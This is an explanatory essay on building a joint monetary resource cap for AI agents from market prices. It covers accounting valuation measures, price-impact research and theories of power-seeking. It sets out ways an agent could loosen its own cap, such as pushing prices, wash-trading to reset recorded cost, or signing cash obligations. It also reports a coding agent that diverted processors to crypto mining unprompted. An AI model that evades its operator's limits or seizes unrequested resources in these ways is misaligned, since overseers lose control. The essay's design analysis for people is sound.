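# Manipulable market prices as the basis for a joint resource cap

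## Why limit an agent's total resources, and why in money

A resource cap is an upper limit on what an AI agent may hold or use. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by acting on its own, for instance by running code, sending messages or buying things. Its resources are whatever lets it do more, such as computing time, data, electricity, money or other people's labour. Operators already limit some of these resources individually. A joint cap limits the weighted total of everything the agent has.

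Adding up different kinds of resources requires a common unit, and money is the usual one. An hour on a graphics processor and an hour of a lawyer's time can be added together because both have a price. But market prices come from trading, so an agent that trades helps set them. It may therefore be able to loosen its own limit without changing the stated amount. No single literature covers this problem. Economists who study trading have worked out how orders move prices, and accountants have long experience valuing assets that nobody trades, but neither group was addressing a cap on an AI agent.

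### Limiting means instead of effects

The main appeal of a resource cap is that it does not depend on knowing what the agent wants. The obvious alternative is to limit the agent's effect on the world directly. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to do this with the utility function U = u − μR, where u rewards the task, R penalizes impact, and μ sets the penalty's weight. R compares the world in which the AI runs with a world in which the signal to switch it on never arrived.

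Defining R is the hard part. Every action changes something, and the physical differences compound over time, so the definition has to pick out the differences that matter. In one proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein choose millions or even billions of miscellaneous variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalize the agent for shifting the probabilities of their values.

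A resource cap needs only an inventory and a limit, but it is cruder than limiting impact directly, because it bounds impact only to the extent that large effects require large resources. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, tips a very close election. They count this as low impact because nobody could have foreseen it. An agent that could foresee such effects could cause large ones with a few cents' worth of fruit, and no resource cap would stop it.

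*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives an inequality that compares sets of options. If an agent gains options, and its old ones keep their value and cost no more than before, then the best result it can expect by its own standards cannot get worse. It may not improve, since the new options may be useless. In reverse, the inequality supports caps, though the paper does not use it that way, because taking options away cannot improve the best result the agent can expect, whatever its goal.

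### Why an agent would want more

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of an agent that needs resources to act. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At each time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions can consume and produce resources, while halting is always possible and requires none. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it follows the best strategy its resources permit. It therefore values resources only because a larger stock makes more actions available, and since it can leave a surplus idle, a larger stock never leaves it worse off.

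The central idea is a "cheap lunch", Benson-Tilsen and Soares's term for a plan within one region that replaces the resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate enough to replace it. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the agent's best strategy leaves idle. Then at least one optimal strategy gathers resources from that region. If those resources also make possible a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, *every* optimal strategy gathers them. The last theorem extends this to regions the agent does care about. The agent still takes the resources as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference that the region's state could make to its utility.

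In a toy example called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of m bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about one region, and at least m bits elsewhere start at 0, every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in that region.

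The model can also represent exchange. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat technology as actions that replace some resources with others, available only to an agent that already has the necessary machines or techniques. A market lets anyone who can pay replace resources in the same way. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training a coding agent at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports an actual case of conversion, in which the agent diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency without being prompted to.

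Researchers disagree about how much the theorems establish about real agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is a perfect maximizer outside its environment. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that their result also relies on particular rules about regions and about how resources generate more resources, so it gives only limited support to claims about agents in general. In a more abstract analysis, Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power serves most goals, but doubts how much the idea predicts, because an observer who knows nothing of an agent's goals often cannot tell which of its options would give it more power.

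In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent would not necessarily pursue something just because it would serve the agent's goals. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank given a safe chance, because Thorstad cares about other things too.

These objections weaken predictions of catastrophe more than they weaken the case for a cap, which assumes only that more resources let an agent do more. They also bear on whether an agent has a reason to manipulate the measurement of its resources. An agent's *headroom* is the cap minus the measured value of what it holds. The agent has a reason to tamper with the measurement only if it has a use for more headroom, as it does when told to maximize profit or to finish a hard task on a tight budget.

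### From a single cap to a joint cap

Suppose an operator lets an agent hold at most 100 hours of processor time at once and sets no other limit. The agent uses its hours for paid work and saves the money. Later it pays an outside firm to run a 10,000-hour computation and send back the answer. The agent never holds more than 100 hours at once, so it complies with the cap. But the cap limits very little, because the agent can store its capability as money, which the cap does not count.

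Separate caps on every resource would close this gap, provided the list were complete. But they take no account of what else the agent has. With caps of 100 processor-hours and $200 in cash, an agent may fill both at once, while an agent with no cash at all cannot have a 101st hour. A joint cap needs a complete list just as much, but it treats everything on the list as one pot:

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ ≤ B

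Each q is the quantity of one resource, each p is its weight, and B is the cap, a sum of money. The weights together form the *price list*. Cash has a weight of 1. If a processor-hour has a weight of $2 and B is $200, the agent may hold 100 hours, $200 in cash, or 50 hours and $100 in cash.

The main argument for the weighted sum is that exchanging one resource for another leaves the total unchanged. When the agent sells 50 hours of processor time at $2 each, the entry for processor time falls by $100 and the entry for cash rises by $100, so the agent gains no room under the cap.

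This holds only if the weights match the rates at which the agent can trade. Suppose the cap is $200 and the price list values an hour at $1, but an hour costs $2 on the market. An agent with $200 in cash has reached the cap. If it spends the cash on 100 hours, they count as only $100, which frees half the cap. The agent can then earn another $100, spend it on 50 more hours, and continue this way until it approaches 200 hours, which would cost $400 on the market.

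### Market prices as the weights

Market prices are the obvious remedy, since they are the rates at which people exchange things. They are also public, so the operator, the agent and an outside auditor can all look up the same figure. And they cover an enormous range of goods, so nobody has to work out from first principles how many processor-hours equal a tonne of copper.

In the plainest sense, a price is the money paid for one unit in an actual trade. A working market usually also has a *bid*, the most that any buyer currently offers, and an *ask*, the least that any seller will accept. The gap between them can be wide. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI models traded on prediction markets, which are exchanges for contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, and the gap was often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 has already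 lost 2 cents on each contract. So even a single well-run market offers more than one candidate for p, and the value assigned to a holding depends on which one is used.

A *price-taker* is a trader too small to affect the price, like a shopper buying a loaf of bread. *Market depth* is the quantity that people stand ready to buy or sell close to the current price. Suppose sellers offer 10 processor-hours at $2 an hour, 10 at $2.50 and 10 at $4. A buyer who wants 5 hours pays $2 an hour and does not change the price. A buyer who wants 25 uses up the two cheaper offers and pays $4 an hour for the last 5, double the starting price. If sellers had offered 10,000 hours at $2, the same order would not have moved the price. A *thin market* is one with so few trades or traders that a modest order moves the price a lot.

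The formula for the joint cap takes each price p as given, which amounts to assuming that the agent cannot influence the price in any market where it holds something.

### Money limits on agents in 2026

Developers now use simpler limits on agents than a joint cap, and most of these limits avoid the valuation problem by counting something other than monetary value.

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose a separate budget for each resource, such as 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside software and $5.00 of external cost. The agent's run ends as soon as any budget runs out. When one agent delegates work to others, a conservation rule keeps their combined use of each resource within the original budget. The motivating case is a group of four agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification, unnoticed, for eleven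 days, at a cost of $47,000.

In one experiment, Ye and Tan ran each of 70 programming problems with and without the contract. The contract cut token use by 90 percent. The success rate was 52.9 percent with the contract and 60.0 percent without it, a difference too small to be statistically significant with 70 problems. The system can count the tokens a call uses only after the call finishes, so an agent can exceed its budget. In another experiment, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

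A major advantage of budgets of this kind is that no trade can change what counts as a token. Their weakness, which motivates the joint cap, is that they don't limit an agent's combined use of resources. Ye and Tan compute a single figure for how close an agent is to its limits, but it is the highest percentage used of any one budget. An agent at 79 percent of one budget and zero of the rest therefore gets the same score as an agent at 79 percent of all of them.

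Payment services limit only money. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, opened a payment service for agents to general use in August 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, an agent pays for things within a session that has a maximum spend and an expiry time. Software outside the agent checks each request before signing the payment, and rejects any that would exceed the remaining budget. The sample code in AWS's developer guide page *Create a payment session* sets a limit of $100 for 60 minutes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, still requires a person to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, observes that permissions for agents in general still centre on price limits, timing and product details.

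A spending limit has no valuation problem because it counts only the dollars the agent spends. For the same reason, it cannot serve as a joint resource cap. If the agent spends $100 on something that later becomes worth $1,000, the record still shows $100, and it omits whatever the agent earns, receives as a gift or diverts from its operator.

*Prediction Arena* comes closest to a cap on holdings. Zhang and colleagues gave each of six models an isolated $10,000 account on the exchange Kalshi, with no borrowing, no transfers and no way to add capital. This limits how much money goes in but not how much the account can grow, and one model's account reached $11,554.85 before falling back. Another rule barred a model from putting more than 15 percent of its account value into any one market. The rule measured each position by what the model had paid for it, but valued the account as cash plus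 the quantity of each contract times its current bid price. This account valuation is the left-hand side of the joint cap, already in use on live markets. Because it used current prices, the amount a model could put into one market rose and fell with them.

Zhang and colleagues state that their agents' positions were too small relative to the market to materially influence prices, although they also report that orders often failed because nobody was willing to take the other side. If the agents could not influence prices, their actions did not change what the sum measured.

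An agent that can move prices can loosen a cap of B dollars, because the quantity of resources B permits depends on the price list. If B is $1,000 and processor time costs $2 an hour, the agent may hold 500 hours. If the price drops to $1, it may hold 1,000. The formula applies in the same way whether or not the agent caused the drop. To prevent this, the operator would have to define B in a way that the agent's conduct can't affect.

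## Four measures of what a holding is worth

A cap of B dollars is well defined only once the operator has chosen how to value a holding in dollars. There are at least four measures to choose from. They all give nearly the same figure just after a price-taker buys something in a busy market, but they diverge when the agent's own orders move the price.

Suppose a unit of some resource costs $10, and every unit the agent buys raises the price by one cent. Once the agent has bought q units, the price is

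p(q) = 10 + 0.01q

The agent buys 500 units one after another, and the price rises from $10 to $15. At the price before the agent traded, the holding is worth 500 × $10 = $5,000. The *acquisition cost*, the total the agent paid, is 500 × an average price of $12.50 = $6,250. The *mark-to-market value*, the quantity held times the latest market price, is 500 × $15 = $7,500.

The *liquidation value* is the money the agent would receive if it sold the whole holding, given that selling lowers the price. Suppose the price drifts back to $10 before the agent sells, and each unit sold then lowers it by one cent. The price falls from $10 to $5 during the sale, so the agent receives an average of $7.50 per unit, or $3,750 in total.

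Under a cap of $7,000, the agent is in breach on mark-to-market value and within the limit on the other three measures.

| Measure | Value of the 500 units | Most units a $7,000 cap allows | Headroom after the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before the agent traded | $5,000 | 700 | $2,000 |
| Acquisition cost | $6,250 | 549 | $750 |
| Mark-to-market value | $7,500 | 474 | −$500 |
| Liquidation value | $3,750 | no limit | $3,250 |

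The last column assumes the agent starts with $6,250 in cash and nothing else, so it has $750 of headroom before it buys. The joint cap was attractive because swapping one resource for another left the total unchanged. Of the four measures, only acquisition cost has that property here. Under mark-to-market value, the swap puts the agent over the cap. Under the other two, the swap increases its headroom, because the extra money the agent paid by pushing up the price no longer counts toward its total. That isn't obviously wrong, because the sellers now have that money.

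The last row has "no limit" because a $7,000 cap on liquidation value would never stop this agent from buying. If each unit sold lowers the price by a cent, the price reaches zero at the thousandth unit, so selling a holding of any size brings in at most $5,000.

### The price before the agent traded

Valuing the agent's 500 units at $10 each comes closest to what an operator probably has in mind when choosing B. This valuation does not depend on how the agent's buying affected the market.

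To keep the agent's influence out of the starting price, the operator has to take the price from before the agent's first trade and keep using it. If the operator instead takes a new starting price before each purchase, the result depends on how the agent divides its purchases. If the agent buys in five lots of 100, the price before the last lot is $14, and the holding is valued at $7,000. If the agent buys one unit at a time, the starting price is only one cent behind the market, and the measure is almost identical to mark-to-market value.

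That price then becomes outdated. If a shortage doubles the price for everyone, the units still count at $10, and the weight no longer matches the rate at which the agent can trade. A fixed price list has the same weakness. The operator could try to update the old price for news while leaving out the agent's effect, but that requires estimating what the price would have been without the agent.

### Acquisition cost and limits on spending

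A limit on holdings valued at acquisition cost counts only what the agent paid for resources it still has, whereas a spending limit counts everything it has ever paid out. The two are easy to confuse because both start from receipts. An agent that buys $100 of processor time every day and uses all of it reaches a $7,000 spending limit after 70 days, though it never holds more than $100 worth at once.

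More seriously, a spending limit leaves out gifts, earnings, and anything the agent makes itself, such as software that other people would pay for. Subtracting the agent's income from its spending would make matters worse, because every sale would then increase what the agent may spend.

A cap on holdings valued at acquisition cost solves only part of this problem. It counts earnings while they remain in cash, and it stops counting things the agent has used up. But it values a gift at zero, and a program the agent wrote at the cost of the computing time that went into it.

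An advantage of recorded cost is that it does not change when the agent later pushes the market price up or down. However, the agent can still reset it by trading. Suppose the price settles at $8 in a market that has become deep enough to absorb large orders. The agent sells its 500 units for $4,000 and immediately buys them back for the same amount. Its recorded cost drops from $6,250 to $4,000, so it gains $2,250 of headroom without changing its holding.

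### Mark-to-market value and the accounting rule

Accountants call the price someone paid for an asset its entry price, and the price a seller would receive its exit price. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement*, which applies to companies that report under international standards, defines an asset's "fair value" as its exit price. One advantage of this for a cap is that a gift or a home-made product gets the same value as an identical thing the agent bought, provided there is a market for it.

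Where an active market quotes a price, the standard forbids adjusting the exit price for the effect of selling a large holding. A company must multiply the quoted price by the quantity it holds, even if normal daily trading could not absorb the holding and an order to sell it all might move the price. Deloitte's *10.4 Inputs to Valuation Techniques* reproduces the American rule, ASC 820, which uses almost the same words. PwC applies the American rule to crypto assets as well. Other rules cover assets without a quoted price.

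Accountants call the forbidden discount a *blockage factor*. The boards that wrote the two rules knew that large holdings tend to sell for less. *Premiums and discounts in a fair value measurement* (2010), an IASB/FASB staff paper, reprints the American board's reasoning from an earlier standard. A task force formed in 2000 had found that the discounts were real and grew with the size of the block relative to daily trading, but that firms measured them in different and largely subjective ways. The board first planned to let broker-dealers keep using the discounts because it understood that these firms sold in blocks. It changed its mind after learning that they often sold in several smaller transactions. The board argued that a discount for size makes companies harder to compare because it depends on how management intends to sell, and that a company that does sell in one block at a lower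 price should report the loss when it sells.

Some commenters on the drafts objected that nobody could sell a large holding for the quoted price times the quantity. The boards accept that fair value does not necessarily represent the value of an entire holding. They regard a blockage factor as similar to a transaction cost, which depends on how the owner chooses to trade. New Zealand's accounting standard-setter, the XRB, reproduces their published reasoning.

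The boards were thinking of investors, but much of their argument also applies to caps. An operator, too, wants a figure on which two auditors would agree, and should not have to ask the agent how it plans to sell. But if a cap copied the rule, an agent could lower the measured value of its holdings by choosing one large contract over many small ones. In Deloitte's example, a company with 10,000 bond futures of $100,000 each may not apply a discount for size, while a company with a single $1 billion forward contract on similar bonds may, because its contract is one indivisible item.

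Price times quantity also lets the agent's latest trade strongly affect the value of its whole holding. In the 500-unit example, every unit is valued at the price of the last one, so a holding that cost $6,250 is marked at $7,500. *Ponzi Funds* (2024) describes the same effect in investment funds. When new money comes in, a fund buys more of the securities it already owns, which raises their prices and its reported return. Investors who cannot tell this "self-inflated" return from a real one send more money, and the fund buys again. The effect is strongest when a fund with a concentrated portfolio becomes large.

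This error overstates the holding's value, which is dangerous for a fund's investors but fairly harmless for an operator enforcing a cap, because buying uses up the agent's headroom faster than its money. But the error does not last. A talk announced by Imperial College London presented a proof that, in one standard model of price impact, this paper profit always disappears, either gradually or during the sale. If the price in the example drifts back to $10, the mark falls from $7,500 to $5,000 while the agent does nothing, and the agent can start buying again. If it bought in small lots and waited for the price to fall back after each one, it could get close to 700 units instead of stopping at 474.

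Selling has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent immediately sells 100 of its 500 units, and the price falls from $15 to $14. It receives $1,450, and its remaining 400 units are worth $5,600 at the market price. Its total drops from $7,500 to $7,050, mostly because the sale lowered the price of the units it kept.

### Expected liquidation value

Outside accounting, the main proposal for correcting mark-to-market values comes from Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*. They point out that a market price is the price of selling a tiny amount, so 10 percent of a company is worth less than ten times as much as 1 percent of it. They would value a holding at what its owner could expect to receive from selling all of it at a reasonable pace.

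Their calculation needs an estimate of how far a sale pushes the price. For the sale of Q units they use

I(Q) = Yσ√(Q/V)

Here I is the expected fall in price as a fraction of the starting price, σ is the asset's daily volatility, V is the number of units that trade on a normal day, and Y is a constant of roughly 1. The square root is an empirical regularity in large trades. The owner sells the first unit at about the starting price p₀ and the last one at p₀(1 − I). Because the fall follows a square root, it averages two thirds of its final size over the whole sale. The value of the holding is therefore

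p₀Q(1 − ⅔I(Q))

For a typical large company with daily volatility of 2 percent and about 0.5 percent of its shares trading each day, a 5 percent holding equals ten days of trading. With Y at 1, selling the holding lowers the price by about 6 percent, and the formula takes about 4 percent off the market value. The discount is larger in markets with less trading. In *Liquidation cost*, Bouchaud told Carver that he had come up with figures like 10 or 20 percent for credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) and bundles of debt.

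Caccioli and colleagues worried most about borrowed money. *Leverage* is the value of an asset divided by the owner's equity, which is what remains after subtracting the debt. A manager with $9 million of shares and $8 million of debt has equity of $1 million and leverage of 9. If selling everything would lower the price by 19 percent, the sale brings in about $7.86 million, which does not cover the debt. On paper the manager had $1 million, and in practice the position was already bankrupt. In general this happens when

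leverage × I > 3/2

For leverage of 9, the threshold is an impact of about 17 percent. The manager cannot escape by selling only part of the position either, because at first the falling price of the unsold shares raises leverage more than paying off debt with the proceeds lowers it.

Caccioli and colleagues give rough order-of-magnitude estimates of the critical leverage: about 100 for a position in S&P 500 futures equal to one day's trading, 17 for a position in Apple shares equal to ten days' trading, and 7.5 for credit default swaps. They say Lehman Brothers and other investment banks had leverage of 30 to 40 before the 2008 crisis. A buyer's own purchases raise the price, so under mark-to-market accounting its leverage looks lower than it is and it gets no warning.

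Caccioli and colleagues were writing for risk managers and regulators, who worry that a reported value is too high. Someone enforcing a cap should worry that it is too low, because a lower value per unit lets the agent hold more under the cap. The correction lowers that value, and the discount on every unit grows as the agent buys up more of a thin market. Caccioli and colleagues trust the formula only for impacts below roughly 20 percent, so where it applies the discount is modest, at most about 13 percent. They expect much larger impacts from hurried sales in markets that cannot absorb them, and in those cases a cap on liquidation value could become nearly as loose as the one in the 500-unit example.

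This gets worse if the operator subtracts what the agent owes. An agent could then borrow $8 million and buy $8 million of assets without changing its total. At liquidation value, the $9 million of shares in the example would count as minus $140,000, so the agent would have more room under the cap than if it held nothing. A cap on what the agent controls has to count the assets in full.

Liquidation value is also a poor match for the purpose of a cap, because it measures the cash an agent could raise. An agent that keeps 500 processor-hours to run a computation gets the same computation whether the hours would sell for $5,000 or $3,750. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) considers a similar owner, an insurance firm that keeps its assets until they expire and so never pays the cost of selling them. It finds the latest market price a poor guide even for this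 firm, because only a vanishingly small amount of supply and demand meets at that price. It favours a value based on supply and demand in a range around the price, which would smooth out fluctuations.

An operator would also have to estimate volatility and trading volume, which the agent's own trades affect. Caccioli and colleagues recommend averaging both over perhaps six months and leaving out the most recent week, because a sudden jump in the discount during a crisis could set off more selling. A long average would also limit how quickly an agent could change its own discount. The economist Robert Engle told Carver that regulators might be able to use liquidation values, but that introducing them would be technically and politically hard.

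### The owner's need for cash

Liquidation value assumes that the owner sells everything. Mark-to-market value makes sense for an owner who does not need to sell anything soon. *Liquidity risk theory and coherent measures of risk* (Acerbi and Scandolo, 2008) presents a general framework that covers both cases and everything in between, in which a portfolio's value depends partly on who owns it.

The four measures start from the prices at which buyers would take successive units. *Liquidity and coherent risk measures* (Scandolo and Acerbi, 2011), a set of slides on the theory, values a portfolio of 36 American stocks in this way, keeping the proportions fixed while increasing the amount invested. Selling the whole portfolio at once would cost 0.2 percent of its value at $1 million and about 11 percent at $100 million. At $100 million, the four stocks that were hardest to sell accounted for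 most of the cost.

Next comes a *liquidity policy*, a description of the portfolios that the owner would find acceptable. The simplest policy is a minimum amount of cash, a. The owner imagines selling just enough to reach it, counts the proceeds as cash, and values everything else at the best price buyers currently offer. If c is the cash already in the portfolio, x the other assets, and r the part sold, the value is

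c + max over r of [L(r) + U(x − r)], subject to c + L(r) ≥ a

L is the liquidation value, and U is the value at the best current bid, or at the ask for anything the owner owes. Taking the maximum means the owner sells whatever sacrifices the least value. The whole portfolio is worth U to an owner who needs no cash and L to one who must hold only cash.

In the 500-unit example, with the price back at $10, the holding is worth $5,000 to an owner who needs no cash. It is worth $4,944 to an owner who must be able to produce $1,000 and $4,325 to one who must produce $3,000. To an owner who has to sell everything, it is worth $3,750.

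This is a sensible way to value a bank or a fund, which may fail if it cannot pay on time. None of these papers was written with a cap in mind, and using the measure for one gives the agent a new way to change the total. The agent could sign a contract that requires it to have $3,000 available next week, which would cut its measured value by $675 while it still held all 500 units.

The total is also no longer a weighted sum. *Liquidity-Adjusted Risk Measures* (Weber, Anderson and colleagues, 2013) proves that an extra dollar of cash raises this kind of value by at least a dollar, and sometimes by more, because the owner then has to sell less. If the agent that needs $3,000 is given $1,000, its measured value rises by $1,421. No fixed price per unit could produce that result, so an operator could not publish a price list and let an auditor add up the entries.

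Every version of liquidation value also depends on the assumed starting price of the sale. The figure of $3,750 applies if the price has returned to $10 before the agent starts selling. If the agent instead sells immediately, and each sale reverses the price effect of one of its purchases, the price falls from $15 back to $10 and the agent recovers the full $6,250. Caccioli and colleagues describe it as controversial whether any of a trade's effect on the price is permanent and, if so, how much.

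## How an agent's own trades move prices

The 500-unit example was based on the assumptions that each purchase added one cent to the price and that the price afterwards either stayed up or drifted back to $10. Researchers have measured how far purchases move prices and whether the change lasts, mostly in financial markets. Those markets are busier than the markets for most things an AI agent might hold, so an order of the same size would probably move prices further in the less busy markets.

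### Why buying raises a price

On a stock exchange, a large buy order quickly uses up the cheapest offers. The offers on display at any moment typically add up to only about 1 percent of a day's trading, according to *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2018). Big buyers therefore split an order into many small ones and place them one after another. Researchers call the series a *metaorder*.

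A buy order raises the price by using up offers, and this effect fades as new sellers arrive. But other traders also draw conclusions from the order. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) include the question of what you should infer when someone who knows more about a company than you do is selling its shares. Presumably the shares are worth less than you thought. Traders who reason this way change the prices they will accept, so the price can stay changed after the offers return.

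### Kyle's model

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how large this second effect should be if everyone reasons correctly. His simplest model has one asset, one round of trading and three kinds of trader. An insider knows the asset's final value, v. Noise traders buy and sell at random, regardless of the asset's value. Market makers take the other side of every order, and competition drives their average profit to zero. Before trading starts, all the market makers know about v is that it is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ.

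The insider orders x units. The noise traders together order u units, a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ, where a negative number means selling. The market makers see only the total, y = x + u, and set the price at their best estimate of v given that total. Suppose they use a straight-line rule:

p = p₀ + λy

The coefficient λ, known as *Kyle's lambda*, is the rise in price for each unit of net buying.

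The insider expects the noise to average out, and so expects to pay p₀ + λx per unit and to make a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. The order that maximizes this profit is

x = (v − p₀) / 2λ

The insider holds back because each extra unit raises the price of all the others.

The market makers know that the insider reasons this way. Their best estimate of v rises with y at a rate equal to the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y. That rate has to equal the λ they started with:

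λ = (σᵥ² / 2λ) / (σᵥ² / 4λ² + σᵤ²)

The only positive solution is

λ = σᵥ / 2σᵤ

If σᵥ is $2 and σᵤ is 100 units, λ is one cent per unit, the same as in the 500-unit example, though in Kyle's auction all the units trade at a single price. Suppose p₀ is $10 and the insider knows that the asset is worth $12. The insider buys 100 units, which raises the expected price to $11, halfway to the true value, and expects to make $100.

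Lambda is large when an insider could know a lot that others don't, and small when there is plenty of noise trading. If noise trading doubles, λ halves. The insider then buys twice as much, so the price reflects as much of the insider's information as before. Kyle measures market depth as 1/λ, the net buying needed to raise the price by a dollar, which is 100 units here. Busy markets may be deep for both reasons. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (Aldridge, 2026) cites earlier evidence that trades based on private information are less common in high-volume stocks. The market for a specialised dataset would be very shallow, since few people trade it and the seller knows far more about it than the buyers do.

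The important feature of Kyle's model for a resource cap is that market makers cannot tell who placed an order or why. An agent that buys 100 units because it needs them raises the price by $1, just as the insider does. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) points out that the price in the model moves toward whatever value the insider believes in, even if the insider is wrong.

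### The square-root law

In Kyle's model, an order four times as large moves the price four times as far. Measurements of real metaorders show that it moves the price only about twice as far. The average impact follows the *square-root law*:

I ≈ cσ√(Q/V)

Caccioli and colleagues used this formula for the fall in price during a sale, with Y in place of c. Q is now the size of the whole metaorder, while V and σ are still the market's daily volume and volatility. With c at 1 and volatility at 2 percent, buying 1 percent of a day's volume raises the price by about 0.2 percent, and buying 4 percent raises it by about 0.4 percent.

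The square-root law applies to the metaorder, which is the whole order that a trader splits into smaller ones. Bouchaud (2024) explains in *The Square-Root Law of Market Impact* that the impact barely depends on the number of pieces or the time taken to execute them, provided the metaorder is not too large a share of trading during that time. So an agent cannot avoid moving the price just by splitting its order.

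The strongest test of the square-root law so far comes from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Earlier researchers mostly had records from one investment firm or one group of clients, and their estimates of the exponent (one half, if the law is exact) ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, had every order for every stock from January 2012 to November 2019, with identifiers for individual trading accounts. They treated an unbroken run of orders from one account in the same direction on the same day as a single metaorder, and estimated the exponent separately for each stock with more than 100,000 metaorders. Because the exchange reshuffled the identifiers in 2015, they counted a stock before and after the reshuffle as two cases, which gave them 2,299 cases in total.

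The exponent averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071 across cases. Sato and Kanazawa then ran the same estimation on simulated price changes that obeyed the square-root law exactly, with an exponent of 0.5. The average was again 0.489, and the spread was nearly as wide. The method therefore slightly underestimates the exponent, and correcting for this gives 0.500. The 1,293 most active traders, analysed one by one, had an average exponent of 0.493, so the law does not seem to depend on a trader's strategy.

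The constant c is less settled. It averaged 0.84 across the Tokyo stocks. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, studied 178 days of trading in Apple shares and also found that a square root fitted better than a straight line or a logarithm, but estimated c at 0.69 before a correction for bias and 0.34 after it. Vasaikar had to reconstruct the metaorders from data without account identifiers, which may explain part of the difference. An operator who wanted to subtract an agent's impact from a market price would need to know c, and if c were off by a factor of two, the estimated impact would be too.

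Bucci and colleagues used about 8 million metaorders that institutional investors placed in US shares between 2007 and 2010 to find the range of order sizes over which the square-root law holds. The law fits orders between roughly 0.1 and 10 percent of a day's volume. Below that range, impact is approximately proportional to size, as in Kyle's model. Above it, they find the data hard to interpret, because orders that large tend to come with special circumstances that also affect the price. If only 2,000 units of a resource change hands each day, an order for 500 is 25 percent of daily volume, which is too large for the law to give a reliable estimate.

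One explanation for the square root starts from orders that people are willing to place but have not yet shown to the market. In the 500-unit example, sellers offered one unit at every cent, so the price rose in a straight line. Suppose instead that offers are scarce near the current price and increase in proportion to the distance above it, so that their density at distance d is kd. Raising the price by I then requires buying all the offers up to that distance, which is Q = kI²/2 units, so I = √(2Q/k). Bouchaud, whose research group developed this theory, says that newer work on the Tokyo data may require some revision of it. *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) presents a rival theory, which predicts a square root for any steady pattern of trading that is unrelated to information, and a relationship closer to a straight line for well-informed traders. If that is right, an agent that trades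 on good forecasts would move prices differently from one that merely buys what it needs.

### Temporary and permanent impact

After a metaorder ends, the price usually moves partway back. The *permanent impact* is the part of the price change that remains after all temporary effects have faded, and the *temporary impact* is the rest. According to the 2017 study *The short term price impact of trades is universal*, one reason for the reversal is that other traders first copy a trade but soon trade in the opposite direction.

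Researchers disagree about how much of the price impact remains after a metaorder ends. In one theory, the price should settle at the average price the trader paid, which under the square-root law leaves two thirds of the peak impact. Some early studies supported this, but they measured the price shortly after the metaorder finished. *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (2019) followed prices for longer. It also found about two thirds of the peak impact at the end of the same day, but the impact then shrank toward about one third after several weeks. The paper mentions an earlier finding that the impact of uninformed trades seems to disappear completely.

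After a metaorder ends, its impact declines quickly at first and then very slowly. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) fits this decline with a model in which the effect of each small trade fades as t^−0.2, where t is the time since that trade. In this model, a metaorder that takes an hour retains 74 percent of its peak impact an hour after it ends, 51 percent after nine hours of trading, and 32 percent after ninety-nine hours, or about three weeks. In the simplest version of the theory in Bonart's *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026), the impact declines by 50 to 60 percent. Bonart thinks the remainder probably fades too in real markets, but weakly and over a long time.

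This dispute has lasted for two reasons. First, prices are noisy. A metaorder that moves the price by 0.2 percent is hard to detect in a stock that moves 2 percent on an ordinary day and perhaps 9 percent in a month. Second, a fund usually buys shares because it expects them to go up. If they are still higher a month later, the purchase may have raised the price, or the fund may have been right. More data of the same kind reduces the noise, but telling these two explanations apart requires someone to trade at random.

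### A market with an exact price rule

Random trades are easiest to study where a formula sets the price. Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that always stands ready to trade. It holds a reserve of "yes" shares, which pay 1 if an event happens, and a reserve of "no" shares, which pay 1 if it doesn't. Under the *constant-product rule*, trades have to leave the product of the two reserves unchanged. If the program holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, the price of a "yes" share is

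n / (n + y)

Suppose the program holds 100 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares, so the price is 0.50, and a trader spends 50 on "yes" shares. The program turns the money into 50 new shares of each kind, which brings both reserves to 150. It then gives the trader enough "yes" shares to bring the product of the reserves back to 100 × 100 = 10,000. With 150 "no" shares, it must keep 66.7 "yes" shares, so the trader gets 83.3. The new price is 150 / 216.7, or about 0.69.

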